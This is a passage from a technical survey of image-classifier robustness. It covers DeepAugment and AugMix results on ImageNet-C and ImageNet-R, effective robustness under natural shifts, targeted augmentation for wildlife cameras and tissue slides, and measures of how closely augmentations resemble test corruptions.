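Hendrycks and colleagues describe DeepAugment's distortions as disjoint from the ImageNet-C corruptions. This is harder to check than it was for AugMix, whose operations are known edits that can be compared with the list of corruptions, because nobody specifies in advance what a scrambled network will do to an image. The results for the two networks suggest there may be some overlap. EDSR alone lowered the error on pixelation from 77 to 46, while CAE lowered it only to 63. EDSR is a super-resolution network,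 built to deal with coarse images, so its distorted outputs may resemble pixelated ones. The same reasoning fails for CAE, a compression network, since training on its outputs did not help with JPEG compression, where the error went from 77 to 78.

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered mCE by 23.1 points. Their separate gains add up to 27.7 points, so the two methods mostly helped in different ways. On ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, the combination lowered mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. The same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images scored 51.7. According to the paper's abstract, the method outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. This result supports that claim for corruptions, though not for renditions.

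Part of the improvement could come from longer training, because the two sets of distorted images triple the training set and each pass through the data therefore takes more steps. Gains of this size also do not require pretrained networks. *PRIME* (2021), which applies random transformations directly to images, had an mCE 2.9 points lower than DeepAugment's, even without a consistency loss. Combining the two methods lowered mCE further, to 51.3.

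### Collecting the renditions

People recognize objects in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and some other primates can also recognize drawings. ImageNet classifiers had little chance to learn this because their training data contains few renditions, if any. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

Hendrycks and colleagues collected what those instructions had ruled out. They searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with terms such as "cartoons", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculptures", "tattoos", "toys" and "video game". Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk filtered the results, and graduate students then checked the remaining images by hand. The set also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, excluding mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the incorrectly collected "pirate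 ship" class.

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classes include goldfish, accordions, castles, volcanoes and about 30 breeds of dog. Some classes differ only slightly, such as toy poodle and standard poodle, and a cartoon may not preserve the difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested each network on the ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes, which they call ImageNet-200, so that a difference in error wouldn't just reflect these classes being easier or harder than the other 800. The paper also includes test sets of storefronts, clothing and naturally blurred photographs. Augmentation clearly helped only on the blurred photographs.

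### Error on renditions

All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s except the one in the last row. The values are error rates in percent, and the last column gives the change in ImageNet-R error from the first row.

| Training or network | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 7.9 | 63.9 | |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | −1.1 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | +4.7 |
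| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | −1.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | −5.4 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | −5.0 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 7.9 | 60.3 | −3.6 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 7.6 | 58.5 | −5.4 |
| DeepAugment, both networks | 7.5 | 57.8 | −6.1 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2 | 57.6 | −6.3 |
| EDSR, CAE and Noise2Net | 7.4 | 56.0 | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | −10.7 |
| ResNet-152, flips and crops only | 6.8 | 58.7 | −5.2 |

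The ordinary network got 7.9% of the photographs wrong but 63.9% of the renditions. Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each lowered the error on renditions by 5 to 6 percentage points. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered it by 10.7 points, almost the sum of their separate gains.

Gains on corruptions did not reliably predict gains on renditions. Training on speckle noise lowered mCE by 8.4 points but ImageNet-R error by only 1.8. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet-1K, lowered mCE by 10.9 points but ImageNet-R error by only 1.1. Style transfer lowered mCE less than either of these methods but lowered ImageNet-R error about three to five times as much as they did. Of the two networks used in DeepAugment, EDSR did better on corruptions and CAE did better on renditions.

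Noise2Net did as well as the version with two trained networks, CAE and EDSR, so the gain did not depend on what those networks had learned about images. Longer training is also a less likely explanation, because in the published pseudocode Noise2Net distorts the images in each batch instead of adding new ones, so the number of training steps per pass through the data stays the same.

A larger network helped about as much as augmentation did. Without special augmentation, ResNet-152 (60 million weights) had an error 5.2 points lower than ResNet-50 (25.5 million). The two improvements can be combined. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error of the still larger ResNeXt-101 from 57.5% to 47.9%.

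Hendrycks and colleagues also report the gap between the errors on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-200, but this number can be misleading. The adversarially trained network had the smallest gap of any ResNet-50, at 43.5 points, but also the highest error on renditions. Its gap was small only because it also made so many errors on ordinary photographs. Effective robustness, a later measure, avoids this problem by comparing each network with others of similar accuracy on ordinary images.

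### How reliable the differences are

The paper gives one error rate per method, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs. For *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each of several methods. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, and the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Cue-conflict images |
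|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 22.2 ± 0.9 |
| Stylized images only | 55.9 ± 0.5 | 25.0 ± 0.3 | 53.7 ± 1.4 |
| Shape-texture debiased | 74.4 ± 0.1 | 27.4 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 1.1 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 73.7 ± 0.2 | 27.8 ± 1.7 | 29.9 ± 2.3 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 72.8 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 32.4 ± 1.5 |

Their ordinary network was 22.8% accurate on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.1% in the 2020 paper, so the absolute accuracies are not comparable. But the gains are similar. CAE raised accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 5.4 in the 2020 paper, and EDSR raised it by 3.7 points, compared with 3.6.

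With CAE, accuracy on ImageNet-R varied by 1.7 points between runs. In the 2020 results, style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment were within 1.1 points of each other, so DeepAugment could have ranked as the best single method by chance.

Kalischek and colleagues also ran a statistical test over all the datasets with a real shift from the training images, and found that no method was significantly better than ordinary training. This is compatible with the gains on ImageNet-R, because the test uses only the ranking of the methods on each dataset, not the size of the differences, and can easily miss a real effect with so few datasets. Kalischek and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that the methods are equal. On ImageNet-R alone, DeepAugment's gains were about three to seven times as large as the variation between runs.

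Hendrycks and colleagues took their results on renditions as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, because renditions have unusual textures and the methods that helped often distort texture. But they did not measure how much each network relied on shape. In Kalischek and colleagues' results, the network trained only on stylized images was by far the best on the cue-conflict images, but the DeepAugment networks did better on renditions. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the stylized-image network had low accuracy on ordinary photographs, which probably lowered its accuracy on renditions too.

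### Whether style transfer gives away the test

ImageNet-R includes paintings, and Geirhos and colleagues also took the styles for Stylized-ImageNet from paintings, in the Painter by Numbers collection on Kaggle. Training on Stylized-ImageNet exposes a network to brushwork and unnatural colours, so the 5.4-point gain may come from exposure to the test style, much as training on speckle noise gives a network an advantage on ImageNet-C's noise.

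AugMix and DeepAugment use no artwork, and they lowered the error on renditions by 5.0 and 6.1 points. A network can therefore gain this much without training on painting styles. Most of style transfer's own gain could still come from the paintings, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

AugMix is also an imperfect comparison, because its training images may share some of the look of graphic art, even though Hendrycks and colleagues chose its operations before ImageNet-R existed. Posterized photographs look rather like cartoons or screen prints, and solarized ones have colours that a camera would not normally record.

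A better test is to use style transfer without paintings. Mummadi and colleagues found that styles from other photographs worked nearly as well, and Lin and colleagues got a similar result with three style transfer methods when there was enough training data. *StyleAugment* (Chun and Park, 2021) did better with photographs, reaching 65.3% accuracy on corrupted images in a nine-class version of ImageNet, compared with 61.1% for Stylized-ImageNet. However, all of these results are for image corruptions.

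Kalischek and colleagues' results come closer to answering the question for renditions. Their table includes a shape-texture debiased network, which was trained on photographs with textures from other labelled photographs to identify both the object and the source of the texture. Without any paintings, it gained 4.6 points on ImageNet-R, about twice as much as the network trained only on painted styles. The two networks differed in other ways, including how well they classified ordinary photographs, but style transfer can evidently help with renditions without using paintings.

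There is also some evidence that stylized photographs are a poor substitute for paintings as training data. When Lin and colleagues tested their classifiers on new photographs from other sources, training on stylized photographs lowered accuracy on one dataset from 82.6% to 77.4%, while training on real paintings raised it to 85.4%. They suggest that painters emphasize what matters for recognizing an object and simplify the rest. Style transfer changes a photograph's surface appearance but keeps its viewpoint and composition, and it cannot produce the exaggerated proportions of a cartoon or the folds of an origami bird.

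Error rates for each kind of rendition would separate the explanations better. If style transfer helped mainly through exposure, its gain should be large on paintings and small on toys, sculptures and embroidery. Hendrycks and colleagues report only the overall error rate across renditions. Their best ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, still misclassified 53.2% of the renditions, compared with 8.0% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

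## Whether the gains carried over to natural shifts, 2020–2023

Apart from ImageNet-R, nearly all the tests described so far used photographs that researchers had edited. Such synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control, but classifiers in use encounter natural shifts, which occur in unedited images from other cameras, places or people. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 trained ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

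In the paper that introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an early version of Taori and colleagues' work, which had appeared in late 2019. They based their response on results from ImageNet-R and three other new datasets. Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own tests.

### Effective and relative robustness

Like mCE, accuracy on shifted images partly reflects a model's general accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on shifted images, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, and its one-point lead on shifted images could come entirely from its higher accuracy on ordinary images.

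They therefore compare each model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. Let acc₁(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the shifted images. Its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy *x* typically reach. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on ImageNet alone, without any special attempt at robustness. They converted each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line.

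Suppose this line predicts 66% accuracy on the shifted images for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 77% for a model with 90%. The 80% model scores 75% on the shifted images, so its effective robustness is 75 − 66 = 9 points. The 90% model scores 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 77 = −1 point. Relative mCE only subtracts clean error, so it doesn't account for how much accuracy a model with a given standard accuracy normally loses.

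A method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, by lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness,

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

where *f′* is the model with the method and *f* the same model without it. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on one of the two video datasets used to test natural shifts. In the video test, a network fails on a frame if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around it. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected for models with their low standard accuracy. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning that they scored 8.5 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 on the video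 test.

### Corruptions as a predictor of natural robustness

The main natural shift in the study was ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The ordinary models were all less accurate on it than on the original test set, and a line fitted to the two accuracies accounted for practically all the variation between models.

If corruption robustness carried over, models with high effective robustness on corrupted images should also be more accurate on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues tested this on models trained with a robustness method or extra data and found a correlation of only 0.24, which means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

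The table gives their results for several ResNet-50s. Corruption accuracy is an average over a wider set of corruptions than ImageNet-C contains. The last column is in percentage points. The two ordinary networks come from different sources.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| Ordinary, second network | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
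| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.21 |
| Four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.6 | 47.9 | 0.55 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |

Using DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on corrupted images by more than 16 points, but the network's ImageNetV2 accuracy stayed at the level predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. DeepAugment alone put the network 0.73 points above the predicted level. This is small next to its gain of about 12 points on corruptions, and the two ordinary networks differ by 0.41 points on the same measure.

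The weak correlation is hard to interpret because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied. All the ResNet-50s in the table lie within a point of the line, and a correlation is usually low when one quantity barely changes. The result suggests that none of these methods helped much on ImageNetV2. It is weaker evidence that corruption robustness is irrelevant to natural shifts in general.

The correlation with corruption robustness varied across other natural shifts. It was −0.01 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes, but 0.61 and 0.52 on two sets of single video frames. On one of these video sets, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised effective robustness by 5.4 points and relative robustness by 6.3. This may be partly because online videos are themselves compressed, but Taori and colleagues leave the question open. They note that such gains did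 not extend consistently to the other natural shifts.

Some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than the average did, but training on them did little to improve it. The correlation between effective robustness on the released brightness images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.56, yet a ResNet-50 trained on changes of brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 of a comparable ordinary network. Similarly, training on changes of saturation reduced the accuracy lost to saturation from 12 points to 1, but reduced the loss between neighbouring video frames only from 19 points to 18.

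### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues' three other datasets tested more specific shifts. The closest to ImageNet-C is Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They found the pictures on Flickr by searching for a class name and the word "blurry". If artificial blur is a good substitute for real blur, methods that help on one should also help on the other.

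The table compares error on these photographs with average error on four of ImageNet-C's blurs. All values are error rates in percent, not divided by AlexNet's error. The last two columns give the reduction from the first row, in percentage points.

| Training or network | Artificial blur | Real blur | Reduction, artificial | Reduction, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | | |
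| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | 4 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 11 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 20 | 7.0 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 | 6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 | 7 | 4.4 |

Every method in the table that helped on artificial blur also helped on real blur, and DeepAugment with AugMix was the best on both. With 1,000 photographs, a 7-point drop in error means 70 more correct answers, which is unlikely to be chance. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions.

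DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered error by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 points on real blur, so about a third of the gain carried over. The ordinary network's error was nearly as high on the real photographs as on the artificial ones, so a lower starting error doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

On real blur, augmentation kept 35 to 60% of its gain, while a larger network and pretraining kept nearly two thirds. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 reduced error on real blur by 4.4 points, about as much as AugMix did, although AugMix had looked clearly better on artificial blur. Tests on artificial blur therefore ranked the best method first but exaggerated the advantage of strong augmentation over a larger network. Some errors on the real photographs may be unrelated to blur, since pictures from a Flickr search can differ from ImageNet in other ways.

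### Storefronts and clothing

Two other datasets changed where or how the pictures were taken, but not texture. StreetView StoreFronts consists of shop fronts cropped from Google StreetView, and the task is to recognize 20 types of business, such as a bakery, a bank or a car wash. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 images from the United States, Mexico and Canada, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changed only the camera, the year or the country.

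DeepFashion Remixed uses photographs of clothing. The 48,000 training images show clothes at medium size, partly hidden and without zoom. Each of the eight shifted test sets changes the size, the amount hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. Because a picture often shows several items and can have several labels, the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks the right labels above the wrong ones.

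In the table, lower scores are better for storefronts and higher scores are better for clothing. The last column averages the scores over the eight shifted sets.

| Training | Storefronts, ordinary test (error, %) | Storefronts, France (error, %) | Clothing, ordinary test (score) | Clothing, shifted (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
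| Style transfer | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |

The ordinary network's error was twice as high on shop images from France as on those from North America, and no augmentation helped much. AugMix lowered the error on the French images by 1.3 points. Style transfer and DeepAugment raised it by more than 2 points, and they raised error on ordinary North American images by about 3 points. Distorting colours and textures may destroy information that matters for telling shops apart, such as signs and lettering, though Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this.

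French shops differ from American ones in architecture and design. Repainting a photograph of an American pharmacy does not give it the architecture or design of a French one, so these augmentation methods gave the network no examples of this difference. The other storefront tests provide little evidence about augmentation, because an older camera or an earlier year raised the ordinary network's error by less than 1.5 points.

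On clothing, every augmentation raised the average score on shifted images by 0.7 to 2.2 points, and raised the score on ordinary images by at least as much. The gap between the two scores was 22 to 24 points for every method. In Taori and colleagues' terms, these methods had positive relative robustness but probably little or no effective robustness, although nobody had fitted the trend line needed to measure effective robustness on this dataset.

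It is hard to predict what an augmentation will do. Hendrycks and colleagues tried Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images, because it imitates partly hidden clothes. It raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer, which doesn't hide any part of the image, raised it to 43.2.

### What the two papers disagreed about

The sharpest conflict was over ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues presented its results as clear evidence that robustness methods can help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet-R and also found a large gain. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 with a ResNet-50.

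The ResNet-50 figure is similar to an earlier result: Hendrycks and colleagues had lowered the same network's error on renditions by 10.7 points. Its error on ordinary photographs had hardly changed, so nearly all of that improvement counts as effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.76 between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R among models that used robustness methods other than adversarial training. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation was only 0.35. Augmentation methods that improved robustness to corruptions therefore usually improved robustness to renditions too, though training on speckle noise was an exception.

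Approaches other than DeepAugment also worked on renditions. AdvProp, which includes adversarial examples in training, had the highest accuracy among models without extra training data, at 57.8%. However, that model started from a more accurate architecture, and its effective robustness was 7.5 points. One network with adversarial training and layers that remove noise from its internal features reached 22.7 points, but these changes lowered its ordinary accuracy.

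The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues list larger networks among the methods that improve it, because ResNet-152 makes fewer errors than ResNet-50 on corruptions and renditions. Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture generally moves a model along the trend line rather than above it, so they would count most of that improvement as higher accuracy rather than robustness. Someone who only wants fewer errors can reasonably prefer the larger network under either definition.

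The results also depend on which shifts are tested. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs chosen by nearly the same rules as the original ImageNet images. Their texture and sharpness don't obviously differ from the originals, so methods that alter texture and fine detail have little to correct. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was put together. Correcting for it reduced the drop in accuracy from between 11 and 14 points to an estimated 3.6. If that is right, much of the drop came from this bias and not from a shift that a robustness method could fix.

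The gains from augmentation carried over to renditions and blurred photographs, which differ from the training images in texture and fine detail. They did not carry over to photographs of buildings in another country, which differ in what they show. Augmentation also did little for ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy there only from 2.2% to 3.9%.

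Both papers made broad claims that went further than this evidence. Taori and colleagues wrote that robustness methods gave "little to no improvement" on the natural shifts then available, but the ImageNet-R results support this only for certain kinds of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, although the methods that did well on ImageNet-C failed on their own storefront images. Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that no method helped consistently and that researchers should test on several shifts, which fits the results of both papers. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues examined a more specific explanation, the visual similarity between augmentations and test images.

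### A controlled comparison of shifts

Natural test sets usually change many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change a method helped with. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, controlled the changes. They treated each image as the product of several attributes, one of which is the label. In a dataset of simple coloured shapes, for example, the network has to name the shape and ignore the colour, which is a nuisance attribute.

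They created three kinds of shift by choosing which images went into the training set. Every test set contained all combinations of attributes equally often.

- **Spurious correlation:** a nuisance attribute goes together with the label in training but not in the test. If most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red, a network can learn colour instead of shape.
- **Low-data drift:** some values of the attribute are rare in training, for instance because only a handful of shapes are red.
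- **Unseen data:** some values never occur in training. The network sees at least two other colours, so it has a chance to learn that colour does not matter.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets show simple shapes, objects or toys. The other two contain real data, one of tissue slides from several hospitals and one of wildlife photographs from several places. The methods included AugMix, AutoAugment and RandAugment, which applies simple operations at random. The study did not test the full AugMix method, because it left out the consistency loss.

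Pretraining and augmentation brought large gains in many cases, but the best method varied with the dataset and shift, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to choose it in advance. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was a learned augmentation based on CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. This augmentation changed the nuisance attribute directly, for example by making a slide from one hospital look as if it came from another. When some attribute values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent method, and CycleGAN and standard ImageNet augmentation helped somewhat.

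Standard ImageNet augmentation consists mainly of edits such as flips and crops, which the ordinary networks in the ImageNet studies already had, so its good result is not evidence for AugMix or DeepAugment. The CycleGAN result is more informative. Wiles and colleagues argue that an augmentation works to the extent that it imitates how images change when an attribute changes. CycleGAN can learn these changes from examples, but someone must first specify the attribute and label the training images with it.

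### Targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, turned this idea into a rule for designing augmentations. They consider models trained on data from many sources, such as cameras or hospitals, that must work on new sources of the same kind. They sort image features by whether they vary between sources and whether they help predict the label across all sources. The table gives examples for automatic wildlife cameras.

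| | Much the same everywhere | Varies between places |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps predict the species** | The animal's appearance | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| **Does not help** | The direction the animal faces | The particular trees in view |

Flipping an image changes only the direction the animal faces, so it does not stop a network from memorizing trees. Replacing the whole background at random removes the trees, but it also removes the habitat, which helps identify the animal. Wild elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemalan forests. A targeted augmentation changes the trees and keeps the habitat.

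Networks learn to associate background trees with particular animals because the training photographs come from few locations. If only two cameras photograph zebras, the background at those two locations predicts zebras in the training data. Adding photographs from more cameras breaks this link, but adding more from the same cameras does not.

Gao and colleagues worked this out for a linear regression model with unlimited data from each of *D* training places. Let *p* be the number of features that vary between places, and *q* the number of those that help to predict the label. Let *K* be the extra squared error, compared with the best possible model, that comes from ignoring all *p* features. When *D* is smaller than *p*, the expected extra error without augmentation is at least

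$$K\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

Generic augmentations such as flips have the same lower bound. Randomizing everything that varies between places always costs exactly *K*, however many places there are. With targeted augmentation, the extra error is at most

$$K\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(q+2)\ln(4Dq)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

Here γ² measures how much places differ from each other compared with the variation within one place, and it must be greater than 1. The number *r* lies between 0 and 1 and must be small enough that *D* exceeds 2(*q* + 2)ln(4*Dq*)/(1 − *r*)².

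In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 500 useless and 5 useful features that vary between places, with γ² = 10. With 200 training places and no augmentation, the extra error is at least (1 − 200/505)*K*, or about 0.60*K*. With targeted augmentation, *r* = 0.23 satisfies the condition, and the extra error is at most about 0.06*K*. The error is lower because the 500 useless features no longer predict anything in training, and 200 places are enough to learn about the other five.

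Real images are not linear, and real datasets are limited. In a simulation with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation helped by keeping the model from memorizing individual examples, but it helped less than targeted augmentation unless the training data covered very many places.

### Wildlife cameras and tissue slides

The first real test was iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, 243 of them in the training set. Gao and colleagues altered the training photographs as follows:

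1. Cut the animal out of its photograph with a mask that marks which pixels belong to it.
2. Find the training cameras that have photographed the same species at least once.
3. Pick a random photograph without an animal from one of those cameras.
4. Paste the animal onto it and keep the label.

Cameras that have photographed the same species are probably in similar habitats, so the new background usually suits the animal. More than a third of the training photographs contain no animal, which leaves many backgrounds to choose from.

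The second test was Camelyon17, where a network classifies small pieces of tissue slides by whether they contain a tumour. The training slides come from three hospitals, and the stains used to make tissue structure visible vary in colour between hospitals. In the training data, colour also correlates with the presence of a tumour, so a network can learn to use colour as a shortcut.

Gao and colleagues used Stain Color Jitter, an existing method that changes the apparent amount of each stain. Let *x* be the red, green and blue light that passes through a point on the slide, as fractions of full brightness, and let *M* be a matrix that records how strongly each stain absorbs each colour. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, the method computes the amounts of stain *S* and then a new colour *x′*:

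$$S=-\ln(x)\,M^{-1},\qquad x'=\exp\big(-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big)$$

It draws α at random near 1 and β near 0. With a single stain, a 10% increase in stain would reduce the light passing through a point from 50% to about 47%. The shapes of the cells, which doctors use to recognize cancer, stay the same.

The table shows results in percent, using macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for Camelyon17. Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. LISA mixes images of the same class from different places to make the network rely less on features specific to one place.

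| Training | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9 | 69.4 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 75.3 |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 | 91.0 | 73.6 |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7 | 90.5 |

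Stain Color Jitter raised accuracy at the new hospital by 25 points, compared with 10 for RandAugment. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds raised the score on images from new cameras by 6.3 points, about twice as much as RandAugment did. The experiments did not test AugMix or DeepAugment.

Earlier work on iWildCam had fitted a line relating models' scores on cameras seen in training to their scores on new cameras. Generic augmentations moved models along this line, as on ImageNetV2, while targeted augmentation raised scores on new cameras above what the line predicted. By the standard of Taori and colleagues, targeted augmentation was one of the few augmentations to bring effective robustness on a natural shift.

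Preserving the habitat also helped. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, the score on new cameras fell from 36.5 to 34.7. The effect was larger for birdsong recordings, which they converted into images for the network. Pasting calls into recordings from the same region scored 37.8, compared with 33.7 for recordings from any region and 27.8 without augmentation.

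Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, and found smaller gains from this stronger starting point. CLIP reached 96.0% at the new hospital without targeted augmentation and 97.1% with Stain Color Jitter. On new wildlife cameras, targeted augmentation raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5. Most of targeted augmentation's 25-point advantage on the tissue slides had depended on starting with an untrained network.

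### The knowledge that targeting requires

Somebody has to know before training what will differ in the new places and which of those differences are irrelevant to the label. The tissue slides required knowing that staining varies between hospitals and measuring how each stain absorbs light. The wildlife photographs required animal masks, photographs of empty scenes and a record of which camera took each picture. Locations were not necessary, since Gao and colleagues scored 36.7 when they pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, practically the same as the 36.5 they got from the species records.

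Preserving a feature during augmentation also assumes that the feature will stay useful. A network that relies on habitat, for example, could misclassify an elephant moved to Guatemala. Gao and colleagues consider such cases unlikely for wildlife cameras, and they aim for good average performance in new places rather than protection against the worst case.

On both image datasets, Gao and colleagues also chose settings by testing on cameras or a hospital that appeared in neither the training set nor the final test. The cameras and hospital in the final test were therefore new to the model, but the designers already knew what kind of change to expect. Stain Color Jitter, for example, was made for the differences in staining that the model was then tested on.

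Designing a method around the test corruptions in this way would have broken ImageNet-C's rule against training on them. Here, though, a hospital that buys a tumour classifier already knows that its stains will differ, so it can still use a method that fixes only stain differences. But the 25-point gain doesn't show that the same network would be more accurate on blurred slides.

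## How closely augmentations resembled the test corruptions, 2021

Stain Color Jitter helped at a new hospital because it imitated how that hospital's images differed from the training images. ImageNet-C's rule against training on the test corruptions is meant to prevent this kind of preparation, and AugMix followed it by leaving out operations that also appear in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues suspected that this was not enough. They measured how closely augmented training images resemble the test corruptions, then built a set of corruptions as unlike the old ones as possible and retested the leading methods on it.

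### Motion blur from shifted copies

In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues trained each network with a single type of operation, such as rotating or posterizing. They applied the operation to each training image several times at random settings and overlaid the results, much as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on translated, sheared or rotated images made far fewer errors than an ordinary network, but those trained on posterized, equalized or solarized images did no better than the ordinary one.

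Motion blur occurs when the camera or the subject moves during the exposure, so the photograph is in effect the sum of many slightly shifted copies. Averaging three copies of an image, shifted by 0, 2 and 4 pixels, gives a coarse version of this blur.

### Distances between edits

Two edits can look alike even if their code has nothing in common, so a list of names is a poor guide to overlap. Mintun and colleagues compared edits by their effect on a neural network instead. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with only the usual flips and crops, so that it had no experience of the edits they wanted to compare. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the numbers in its last hidden layer, just before the network assigns a class, when it receives image *x*. The features of an edit *t* are the average change that it causes in these numbers:

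$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The average runs over a fixed random sample of 100 training images. Two edits count as similar if the distance between their features is small.

An augmentation method produces many different edits at random, and so does a corruption, since fog differs from one image to the next. Write $\bar f_a$ for the average features of the augmentations and $\bar f_c$ for the average features of one corruption. One could compare the two by the distance between these averages, a simple form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

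$$d_{\text{MMD}}=\big\|\bar f_a-\bar f_c\big\|$$

Mintun and colleagues proposed the minimal sample distance (MSD) instead. It is the distance from the average corruption to the closest augmentation in a random sample 𝔸:

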